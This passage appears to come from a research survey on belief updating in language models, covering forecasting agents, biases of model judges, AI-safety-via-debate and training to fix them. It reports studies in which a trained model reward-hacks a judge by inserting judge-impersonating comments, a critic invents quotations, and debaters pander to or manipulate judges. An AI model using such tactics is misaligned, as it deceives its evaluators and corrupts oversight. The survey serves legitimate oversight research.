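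This result is stronger evidence against the estimated likelihoods than against Bayes' rule. When the model rated the raw search results without a summary of earlier evidence, the best discount was 0.05 or less, so the ratings were almost useless. In the best version, the model rated short summaries and also had access to the earlier evidence.

The rating scale also limits how far one result can move the forecast. To avoid infinite ratios, the program adds 0.5 to each rating, so the largest possible ratio is 10.5/0.5 = 21. The best version used a discount of 0.35, so even an official announcement that settled the question could raise a probability of 50% only to 74%. A model that updates its own belief has no such limit. It can also reinterpret an earlier result, as the WorldAtlas run did with the fixed maps, whereas the program never revises a term it has already added.

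### Training forecasters to update

Two projects from late 2026 train models to gather and use evidence. Chai and colleagues gave a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model a tool for writing a belief state whenever it finishes a line of research. The system then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the question and its notes. Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage without knowing the outcome. One criterion is whether the size of a change in probability matches the new evidence.

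Even before training, the notes improved the Brier score from 0.221 to 0.193 on 126 Polymarket questions. After training, the better of two versions improved during research from 0.177 at its first belief state to a final score of 0.147.

In one run, the model gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 during a particular week, because it had found a report of a higher price. It then found that only prices after the prediction market's creation counted. This made the report irrelevant, and the model correctly stopped counting it, lowering its forecast in stages to 45%. The price did not reach the target under those rules.

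More research did not always improve forecasts. On ForecastBench, the second trained version's average confidence rose from 70% to 75% between its first and last belief states, while its Brier score rose from 0.176 to 0.183 (lower is better). Belief entrenchment would produce this pattern of higher confidence without higher accuracy.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast the same event on several dates, rewarding each forecast according to the eventual outcome. To test whether the gains came from better searching or from better use of the articles found, they gave the original model's articles and the trained model's articles, as separate sets, to several models that could not search. Brier scores in this study are higher than those above because they add up the errors over all possible answers.

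Articles from the trained model improved every reader's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When both models had the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06. It led by 0.035, more than half of that advantage, when neither model saw any articles. Training therefore improved the model's starting probabilities at least as much as its use of evidence.

Carrying a written belief from one date to the next brought no further gain. The version that kept its notes scored 0.630, and the version that started afresh each time scored 0.626. Ye and colleagues suggest that training never rewarded the model for writing notes that helped later forecasts. The result is consistent with the benefit of written beliefs within a single run, since notes from weeks earlier may be out of date and a fresh search can replace them.

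### Standing against human forecasters

Chai and colleagues provide a recent comparison, from August 31 to September 5, 2026. They use market prices at the submission deadline to represent human forecasters:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Correct side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.134 | 82% |
| Trained 35-billion-parameter model | 0.147 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.153 | 76% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.172 | 73% |
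| GPT-5.5 | 0.205 | 70% |

The market did best, but 126 questions are too few to be certain of its lead over the trained model. If the difference in score had a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, its average would have a standard error of 0.013, as large as the lead. The market's lead over GPT-5.5 is clearer and came partly from GPT-5.5's overconfidence. When GPT-5.5 was more than 80% sure, it was right 79% of the time, while the market was right 95% of the time.

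In the study by Ye and colleagues, every model forecast less accurately than the crowd on questions from March to May 2026. The crowd typically assigned the true outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as their best trained model did. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, tested on questions from late 2025, beat a simple combination of market prices and base rates. Its clear advantage was on the data questions, where the comparison used only a base rate. On the market questions, its prompt included the market price, and its improvement on that price was not statistically significant.

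Newer models have since appeared, so the remaining gap may have narrowed or closed. The comparisons also measure one system against the combined judgment of many traders, which is a harder standard than a typical human forecaster. Because agents can often find the market price while searching, a score close to the market's does not show that a model could have reached the same probability from the news alone.

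## Models as judges

Essays, summaries and chat replies can't be scored against an outcome the way forecasts can, so developers often use a language model to grade them. A model judge may score one answer, for example from 1 to 10, or compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers use these verdicts to rank models on benchmarks, select the best of several drafts and decide whether another model's code is correct. They also use them as rewards in training, which can pass the judge's biases on to the model being trained.

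Some of a judge's biases are fixed preferences for certain kinds of text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour their own outputs and text that resembles what they would write. Such preferences apply wherever the answer appears in the prompt, whereas an updating bias depends on how the judge receives the evidence, such as which answer comes first or whether somebody objects after the verdict.

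Length bias and order bias can occur together. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. Some of those wins may have been deserved, since a longer summary can hold more facts. When the researchers matched the lengths to within about a word on average, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%, but the order of the summaries still changed many verdicts.

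### Position bias and the swap test

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. The swap test detects it by showing a judge the same pair of answers twice, in both orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a change in the preferred answer a position flip. Swapping two answers can't change which is better, so a flip shows that at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if it is unclear which.

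The table compares four imaginary judges on a pair in which answer A is better. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts across both orders of the answers, and consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders.

| Judge | Choice when A is first | Choice when B is first | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | A | B | 50% | 0% |
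| Tosses a coin | A or B | A or B | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the better answer | A | A | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the worse answer | B | B | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish the first judge from random guessing. The last judge passes the swap test perfectly, choosing the same answer whichever order the two are shown in, but a judge that always preferred the longer answer would pass too.

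Chance can also cause flips. If a judge picks A with probability *p* in either order, it flips with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports flip rates of 79% for a Gemma judge and 53% for a Yi judge, too high for chance alone, and 47% and 42% for Llama and Qwen judges, which chance could explain. The direction of the flips is more informative than the rate, because chance should make a judge pick the first position both times about as often as the second position both times. A clear imbalance therefore indicates position bias.

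Judges that score a single answer can have a similar problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) explains that when the prompt lists a description of each possible score, a judge may favour a score because of its place in the list. The paper's test puts every score in every place equally often, because swapping two items isn't enough.

### How large the bias is

Stronger judges flip less often. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited eight judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead them. The flip rate was 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for four releases of MiniMax's M2 model. The newest release, M2.7, had the highest rate of the four, so an upgrade does not guarantee a less biased judge.

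Across the eight judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.96. Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because every flip includes a wrong verdict, so a judge that flips often can't be very accurate.

Some newer judges change their verdicts even less often. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,850 pairs in both orders. JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities without text, changed its verdict on 95 of them (5%) and was at least 90% confident in only three of those 95. GPT-6 Astra was the most stable judge in the comparison.

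How often a judge flips also depends on how similar the answers are in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easier set the answers came from six models of varied ability, and in the harder set they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often swapping the answers produced an inconsistent verdict, including changes between a preference and a tie:

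| Judge | Answers of varied quality | Answers of similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 57% |
| Human raters | 15% | 33% |

The human figures are not a pure measure of position bias, because a different person judged each order and people disagree.

A simple model shows why the order matters more when the answers are similar. Suppose that coming first adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds of winning. If the judge otherwise favours A by 2, A leads by 2.5 when it comes first and by 1.5 when it comes second, so it wins both times. If the judge favours A by only 0.3, A leads by 0.8 when it comes first but trails by 0.2 when it comes second, so the order decides the winner. A flip rate therefore depends on the difficulty of the pairs as well as the judge's bias, so rates from different benchmarks are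 not directly comparable. Training rewards often depend on comparisons between similar answers from one model, where the bias changes the verdict most often.

A judge's favoured position can also change with the layout of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues placed the article either before or after the two summaries. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

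GPT-4o-mini's position bias also changes direction between studies. It favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it chose the second position both times for 273 pairs and the first position both times for 27. A label such as "primacy" therefore describes how a judge behaves with a particular prompt.

Allowing ties complicates the measurement, because a judge can become more consistent partly by declining to pick a winner. When Zarei and colleagues had judges compare the summaries on one criterion at a time, offering an "Equal" option and requiring a written analysis before the verdict reduced inconsistency by 44 to 65% compared with making neither change. But the judges then called between half and two-thirds of the comparisons equal in both orders, and consistently picked a winner in only 9 to 29%. In a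 separate test of overall verdicts, offering "Equal" on its own made the judges less consistent in six of eight settings.

### The same argument as evidence and as a rebuttal

A judge may also have to respond to an objection after it has ruled. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether models weigh an argument differently when a user presents it as a rebuttal. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets and wrote out their reasoning. For each model, Kim and Khashabi selected questions that another model had answered differently. The tested model was right on about half of these, and the other model was right on the rest.

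In the judging condition, the model saw both arguments in one prompt and chose between them. In the rebuttal condition, its own argument was its previous turn in a conversation, and the challenger's argument arrived as the user's reply. The table shows how often each model adopted the challenger's answer:

| Model | All challenges, side by side | All challenges, as a rebuttal | Wrong challenges, side by side | Wrong challenges, as a rebuttal |
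|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 36% | 13% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 34% | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66% | 75% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 38% | 36% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 32% | 37% | 22% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 86% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% | 65% | 26% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 78% | 36% | 67% |

Seven of the eight models yielded more often to the rebuttal, though the difference for DeepSeek V3 was not statistically significant. Attachment to an earlier answer should have made them yield less often, because only the rebuttal condition presented that answer as the model's own. The eighth model, GPT-4o mini, did not yield more often to the rebuttal, perhaps because attachment had a stronger effect than the user's objection.

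The rebuttal format made models more willing to switch, but only slightly worse at telling good challenges from bad ones. If every model had started out right on half of the questions, the average final accuracy would have been about 62% with the arguments side by side and 61% after a rebuttal. The willingness to switch lowers accuracy much more when a judge's first verdict is usually right. Suppose that Llama 3.3 70B's first verdict is right 90% of the time, that somebody challenges every verdict, and that the measured rates still apply. Its final accuracy would be 58% if it compared the arguments side by side and 27% if it received each challenge as a rebuttal.

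Kim and Khashabi also varied the wording of the challenge. These are averages over the eight models:

| Form of the challenge | Adopted when right | Adopted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, with full reasoning | 66% | 45% |
| Formal, with half the reasoning removed | 52% | 34% |
| Formal, answer only | 32% | 16% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 65% | 43% |
| Casual remark on where the arguments diverge | 59% | 38% |
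| "The answer should be C." | 93% | 76% |

Reasoning is evidence, so a model should respond more to an argument than to a bare answer. The models tested were more likely to switch answers when a separate model rated the challenger's reasoning more highly than their own. But adding a full argument for a wrong answer raised its adoption rate from 16% to 45%, so the models often failed to find the flaw.

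The effect of casual wording is less clear. Of the casual challenges, only the flat assertion "The answer should be C" was more persuasive than the full formal argument. Both casual challenges that only named an answer were far more persuasive than the formal one that did the same, but tone was not the only difference. The formal prompts included a request to weigh the challenge against the model's earlier analysis, and "The answer should be C" could have acted as an instruction.

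*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, as judges of 100 pairs of chat answers. The judges changed 1% of their verdicts when they received the same prompt again, and none after a neutral request to reconsider. They changed 49% when a follow-up message argued for the answer they had rejected, and 74% when the message cited experts who disagreed.

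In a second test, each message argued for an answer chosen without regard to the judge's first verdict, so about half of the messages supported that verdict. The judges changed 19% of their verdicts, but they moved away from the recommended answer about as often as towards it. The messages may therefore have worked more as hints that the first verdict was wrong than as arguments for an answer.

A model judge that receives objections needs a way to correct real mistakes without favoring whoever objects. Kim and Khashabi suggest presenting the disagreement to the model as a comparison in a new session. Position bias can affect the result, so the comparison should be run in both orders.

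### When several judges discuss a verdict

Some systems use a panel of models as judges and let them exchange views before giving a final verdict. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from different companies whether pieces of code were correct, then showed each model the others' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. After one round of this exchange, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. These figures cover only the 291 of 600 cases in which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, and those cases were easier than average.

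The judges' arguments contributed little to their agreement. Asking the judges to reconsider without showing them any other views reproduced 80% of the rise in unanimity, and showing them the others' verdicts without the reasoning reproduced 91.5%. The full discussion raised unanimity by only about four percentage points more than the verdicts alone did.

Before the discussion, the majority was right in 65% of cases that split four to three and in 86% of the others, so a close vote meant the decision was more likely to be wrong. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous, so disagreement no longer helped identify errors.

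Following a majority can be rational. Suppose a judge and its six peers are each right 70% of the time, and five of the peers disagree with the judge while the sixth agrees. If all their errors are independent, the judge's confidence should fall from 70% to 7%. But if the five opponents always make the same errors, they count as one vote, which cancels the sixth peer's vote, and the judge should stay at 70%.

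Real panels of model judges are less independent than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that judges in the minority switched much more often than judges in the majority, whichever side was right, unless the panel was diverse. However, GPT-4o jurors hardly ever changed their votes in the simulated jury of *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026). That experiment had only three runs per condition.

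Discussion can also increase position bias. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) paired a judge with a critic and applied the swap test to the judge's final verdict. DeepSeek-V3 was consistent on 82% of pairs when judging alone and 72% after one round with a critic, and its consistency did not recover after two more rounds. Consistency fell in every judge-critic pairing tested. The instructions encouraged the critic to disagree, so weak objections may account for part of the drop. When another model instead read several independent verdicts and then gave the final one, consistency stayed close to that of a single judge.

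Feng and colleagues got mixed results when three copies of one model, each with a different role, discussed which answer was better. Discussion raised the rate of inconsistent verdicts from 13% to 33% for Qwen3-4B on answers of varied quality, but lowered it from 65% to 52% for Qwen3-30B on answers of similar quality. The researchers suggest that an early argument can set the direction of a discussion because later speakers build on it instead of checking it. In one transcript, the first speaker wrongly denied that the Chicxulub asteroid impact had produced tektites, a kind of natural glass. The other two agreed, and the panel chose the worse answer.

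The evidence for this explanation is weak. Feng and colleagues offer it as a possible reason, based on their reading of selected transcripts. The three speakers were the same model, so they may have shared the false belief from the start. The discussions also remained less consistent than a single judge when all the speakers argued simultaneously, which removes the first speaker's advantage within a round. A direct test would change only who speaks first and measure how often the final verdict changes.

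## Models as overseers: debate and related schemes

A judge that can solve a problem can check an answer against its own solution. It loses that check when the model it grades is more capable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science, a project that even an expert would find very hard to judge directly. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people or weaker models supervise such systems, usually with help from other AI systems.

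One such method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two strong models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, a person or a model, picks the winner. In a common variant, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for an answer unopposed.

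### The premises of debate

Suppose a model presents a forty-step proof that is too long for the judge to check. If an opponent points out a division by zero in step 23, the judge has to check only that step. Debate could therefore let a weak judge reach good verdicts on work far beyond its own ability. The argument rests on four premises, and updating biases threaten each of them:

| Premise | Bias that threatens it | How it could fail |
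|---|---|---|
| Truth is easier to defend than falsehood | Belief entrenchment | A debater becomes convinced of a false answer and defends it as well as a true one |
| An opponent exposes the flaws in a false answer | Errors that the debaters share | Two copies of one model overlook the same flaw |
| The judge responds when an opponent exposes a flaw | Attachment to an earlier answer, or a failure to use a successful check | The judge keeps its first answer, or recognises the flaw and accepts the answer anyway |
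| The judge's errors do not favour falsehood | Order effects, anchoring, and too much weight on repetition or source labels | A debater with a weak case wins by exploiting these effects |

A judge can also respond too strongly to an argument. The models that Kim and Khashabi tested often yielded to wrong rebuttals, and a critic could persuade such a judge to reject correct answers.

When researchers assign debaters their sides, each answer has a defender whether or not it is correct. The existence of an objection therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only its content is evidence. If a critic can choose whether to agree, its choice is also evidence, and a judge should give that choice more weight the more accurate the critic is.

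### Debate with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with strong prior beliefs. Their judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness". GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite web sources that the judges could not see. The consultant argued for the true answer about half the time.

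| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Judges' final accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Most of this advantage came from the mainstream judges. Among sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points and was not statistically significant. Mainstream judges changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates.

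Consultancy also shows how far a one-sided case can move people. Judges switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued against their wrong answer, and 51% of the time when it argued against their correct answer. They were therefore somewhat sensitive to the quality of the case, but they often switched to whichever side the consultant defended.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of debate. All the debate judges had already taken part in consultancy, and the researchers had selected 51 of the original 68 judges for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. Accuracy started out similar in both groups of sessions, but careful judges might gain more from any kind of help. The seven-point rise within debate doesn't depend on the comparison, though some of it could come from judges having longer to think.

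Speaking order is another possible influence, since debater A spoke before debater B in each round. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the model judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, significantly favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of debaters when that speaker could read the first one's latest argument. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, because the second speaker gets an extra chance to reply. Researchers can cancel a position bias by swapping the arguments when both debaters write at the same time, but not when one argument answers the other.

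In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". They made their arguments simultaneously, and the order of the arguments was swapped in half of the debates. Human accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate and fell from 51% to 49% after consultancy.

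The 16-point rise overstates what people learned from the debate. There were two possible answers, so people who were only guessing would average 50%. If a group of guessers happened to start at 41%, it would be likely to improve by about nine points after a debate that taught them nothing. The final accuracy is better evidence, and it was 61% when the researchers combined this group with another that had read debates of the same kind.

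### Debate with model judges

Results for model judges are less consistent. In the same study, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not quite significant, and Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones. This resembles belief entrenchment, but the model may have just followed its instructions more closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs rose from 4% to 20%.

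In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when a critic helps a model judge. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle. In debate, another copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge then decided whether it was correct. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also checked a sample of transcripts to see whether judges had worked through the problem themselves before giving a correct verdict.

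| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

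Debate helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic can identify correct solutions better than the judge can alone, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in the successful pairs and neither held in the others, so we can't tell from five pairs how much each one matters. The successful pairs were also the most capable. Still, the drop in checking suggests that a critic can make a weak judge do less of its own work.

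Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. The experiment therefore supports the premises that an opponent exposes flaws and that a capable judge responds to them, but it offers little support for the premise that truth is easier to defend, since the defence rarely changed the verdict.

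These judges could see the whole problem. In some earlier experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and debate helped partly because they quoted it to the judge. The web sources in the COVID-19 study may have had a similar effect. Such gains show that debate can supply missing evidence, but not that it corrects how a judge weighs the evidence it already has.

### Debaters' confidence and beliefs

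Debaters may also update badly on each other's arguments. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of three speeches, every debater privately estimated its probability of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% after the closing ones. In 62% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or higher.

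Prasad and Nguyen overstate the case when they call these pairs of estimates logically impossible. Each debater had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so both could occasionally have good reason to be confident. The averages are harder to justify, because exactly one side wins each debate and well-calibrated estimates must therefore average 50% over all debaters. The predictable rise in the estimates also violates the martingale property.

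Confidence rose even when a model debated an identical copy of itself. When the prompt stated that each side had exactly a 50% chance of winning, average confidence started at 50% and still rose to 57%. One possible cause is choice-supportive bias, because the models reread their own speeches. Their assigned role as advocates may also have influenced their private estimates.

A judge can still find the truth when debaters are overconfident, because a debater with an assigned side needs to find its opponent's mistakes, not estimate its own chances of winning. Overconfidence is a greater problem when a critic may choose to agree, because a critic that cannot recognise a good reply will persist with a bad objection. It also matters if the judge treats a confident tone as evidence.

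Carro and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 145 moral and other contested questions, then had each argue both sides. All four were more persuasive when they defended the position they already held. The researchers see this as support for debate, since it suggests that models argue less persuasively for claims they do not believe. But if a model believes something false, the same tendency would make it more persuasive when it defends the falsehood.

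The judge's own beliefs may explain part of the result. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models argued for it. If the judge and the debaters hold similar views, the debaters will win more often when they defend those views, even if they argue no better. GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without seeing whole debates, and rated the arguments against a model's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The judge may therefore have favored conclusions it already accepted over better arguments.

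The debater models also often chose to defend the judge's presumed view instead of their own when a description of the judge suggested that it would disagree with them. If both debaters can do this, a judge that is wrong may never hear the opposing argument.

### Rhetoric and human verdicts

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether manipulative rhetoric can change the outcome of a debate (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). The judges were 369 people, who each read one debate about a detective story. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had one side use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which meant repeatedly appealing to facts from its opening speech. The true side used each technique in some debates, and the false side used it in others.

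On average, the techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The study therefore supports an overall effect of manipulation but does not establish which techniques work.

The researchers also selected debates likely to show an effect. Six language models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They regenerated each rejected debate until it passed. The 8.6-point shift is therefore probably larger than a random sample of jargon-filled or wordy arguments would produce. But training a debater to win would also select for text that sways a judge, so the selected debates may be closer than a random sample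 to what a trained debater would write.

Manipulation could help either side of a debate, so the result does not show that rhetoric favours falsehood. Suppose judges would be right 60% of the time without manipulation. An 8.6-point shift would lower their accuracy to about 51% if only the false side used manipulation, and raise it to about 69% if only the true side did. The effects might cancel if both sides used it, but the study included no such debates. Manipulation threatens accuracy most when a model with a weak case relies on it more than its opponent does.

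Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to an advantage for the first speaker, but it could also come from the evidence in the stories. Their balanced design, which they argue rules out confounding, had the true side speak first in two stories and second in the other two, but never changed the order within a story.

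Among participants who explained their verdicts, the side that spoke first won 72%, 66%, 71% and 49% of the verdicts in the four stories. These results do not establish that speaking first helped, because with only four stories, the first speaker may have had the more convincing case in three of them. Running each story in both orders would separate the effect of order from the strength of the case. This problem does not affect the 8.6-point estimate, because the researchers manipulated both sides of every story.

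Awareness of the manipulation offered limited protection. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants, but were no more accurate about the culprit.

### Noise averages out, but debaters can exploit a bias

Random errors by a judge are manageable because developers can average several verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts correct solutions 70% of the time and incorrect ones 30% of the time, at random. With one vote per solution, an incorrect solution outscores a correct one in 9% of comparisons. With eight votes per solution, this falls to about 3%.

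Suppose that adding a certain phrase to an incorrect solution makes the judge accept it 80% of the time. The incorrect solution then outscores the correct one in 24% of comparisons with one vote each, and in 57% with eight. With hundreds of votes it would nearly always win, because averaging removes the random errors that had partly hidden the bias.

A judge's systematic errors do more damage when developers use its verdicts as training rewards. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, because no phrase reliably triggers them. But if a phrase consistently raises the score of wrong answers, a model that happens to produce it will learn to use it more often. A judge can therefore perform well on ordinary answers, where the phrase is rare, and fail badly on answers from a model trained on its verdicts.

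Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this during training at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The reward was the share of eight independent votes that accepted the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

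With no critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments, and by 60%, almost all did. It also learned to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Averaging eight votes from the same judge did not prevent any of this.

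In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts then tracked correctness for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. It also stayed near its peak, which was the larger benefit because developers can't tell when to stop training if nobody knows the right answers.

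The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost all problems. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

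When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable. Rebuttals had not helped the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested, but those judges did not face a critic trained to deceive them. A reply also gave no advantage with the standard judge in early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, so rebuttals may matter mostly when the judge is easy to mislead.

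Telling the critic to be honest did not help. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, and another told it to make the strongest possible case against every solution, but training produced the same adversarial, nitpicking behaviour with both. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, and it improved only slowly. It had learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task, so it could often tell whether a solution was correct but could not persuade the judge. This is evidence against the premise that the judge responds to exposed flaws.

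A debater can exploit only a bias that its own text can trigger. It doesn't choose its position in the prompt, and developers can limit the length of its arguments. But it does choose its tone, its jargon, the numbers it mentions and the sources it claims to quote. Kawada and Kellis found that models accept their own typical mistakes far more readily than other errors, so a debater could also benefit from learning which wrong answers the judge tends to give.

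## Whether training or procedure removes the biases

A judge with fewer updating biases would give a debater less to exploit. To reduce these biases, developers can train the model further or change how they present evidence and combine the model's answers. Training adds no computation to each later question, but it requires access to the weights and may help only on tasks like those in the training data. Changing the procedure works on any model, but it usually means running the model more times per question.

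### Imitating an ideal updater

Bayesian teaching trains a model to copy the guesses of an ideal updater, including the wrong ones. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested it on a game in which a model learns a simulated user's preferences over five rounds, with three flights to choose from in each. Tsvilodub and colleagues later used the same game. The ideal updater starts with 624 possible sets of preferences, all equally likely, and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. It isn't told the user's preferences, so many of its early recommendations are wrong.

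The researchers fine-tuned three models on these recommendations. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same models on the flights that the users actually preferred. The table shows accuracy on new flights after one round and after five:

| Model | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on correct answers | Fine-tuned on the ideal updater's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
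| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The ideal updater's accuracy rose from 58% to 81%, compared with 33% for random choice. Without fine-tuning, the models' accuracy barely changed after four more rounds of evidence. Both kinds of training made the models respond to accumulating evidence, and training on the guesses worked better than training on the correct answers.

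A plausible reason is that the ideal updater's guesses are less noisy than the correct answers. Suppose the evidence so far gives flight A a 60% chance of being the user's favourite. The ideal updater recommends A every time, while the correct answer is A in only 60% of such cases. A model could eventually learn to recommend A from either source, but it needs fewer examples if all of them recommend A.

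The skill carried over to related tasks. Models trained only on flights improved from 36–41% to 59–66% at recommending hotels, and from 43–59% to 69–73% at recommending real products in a simulated web shop. Training directly on the shopping task worked even better.

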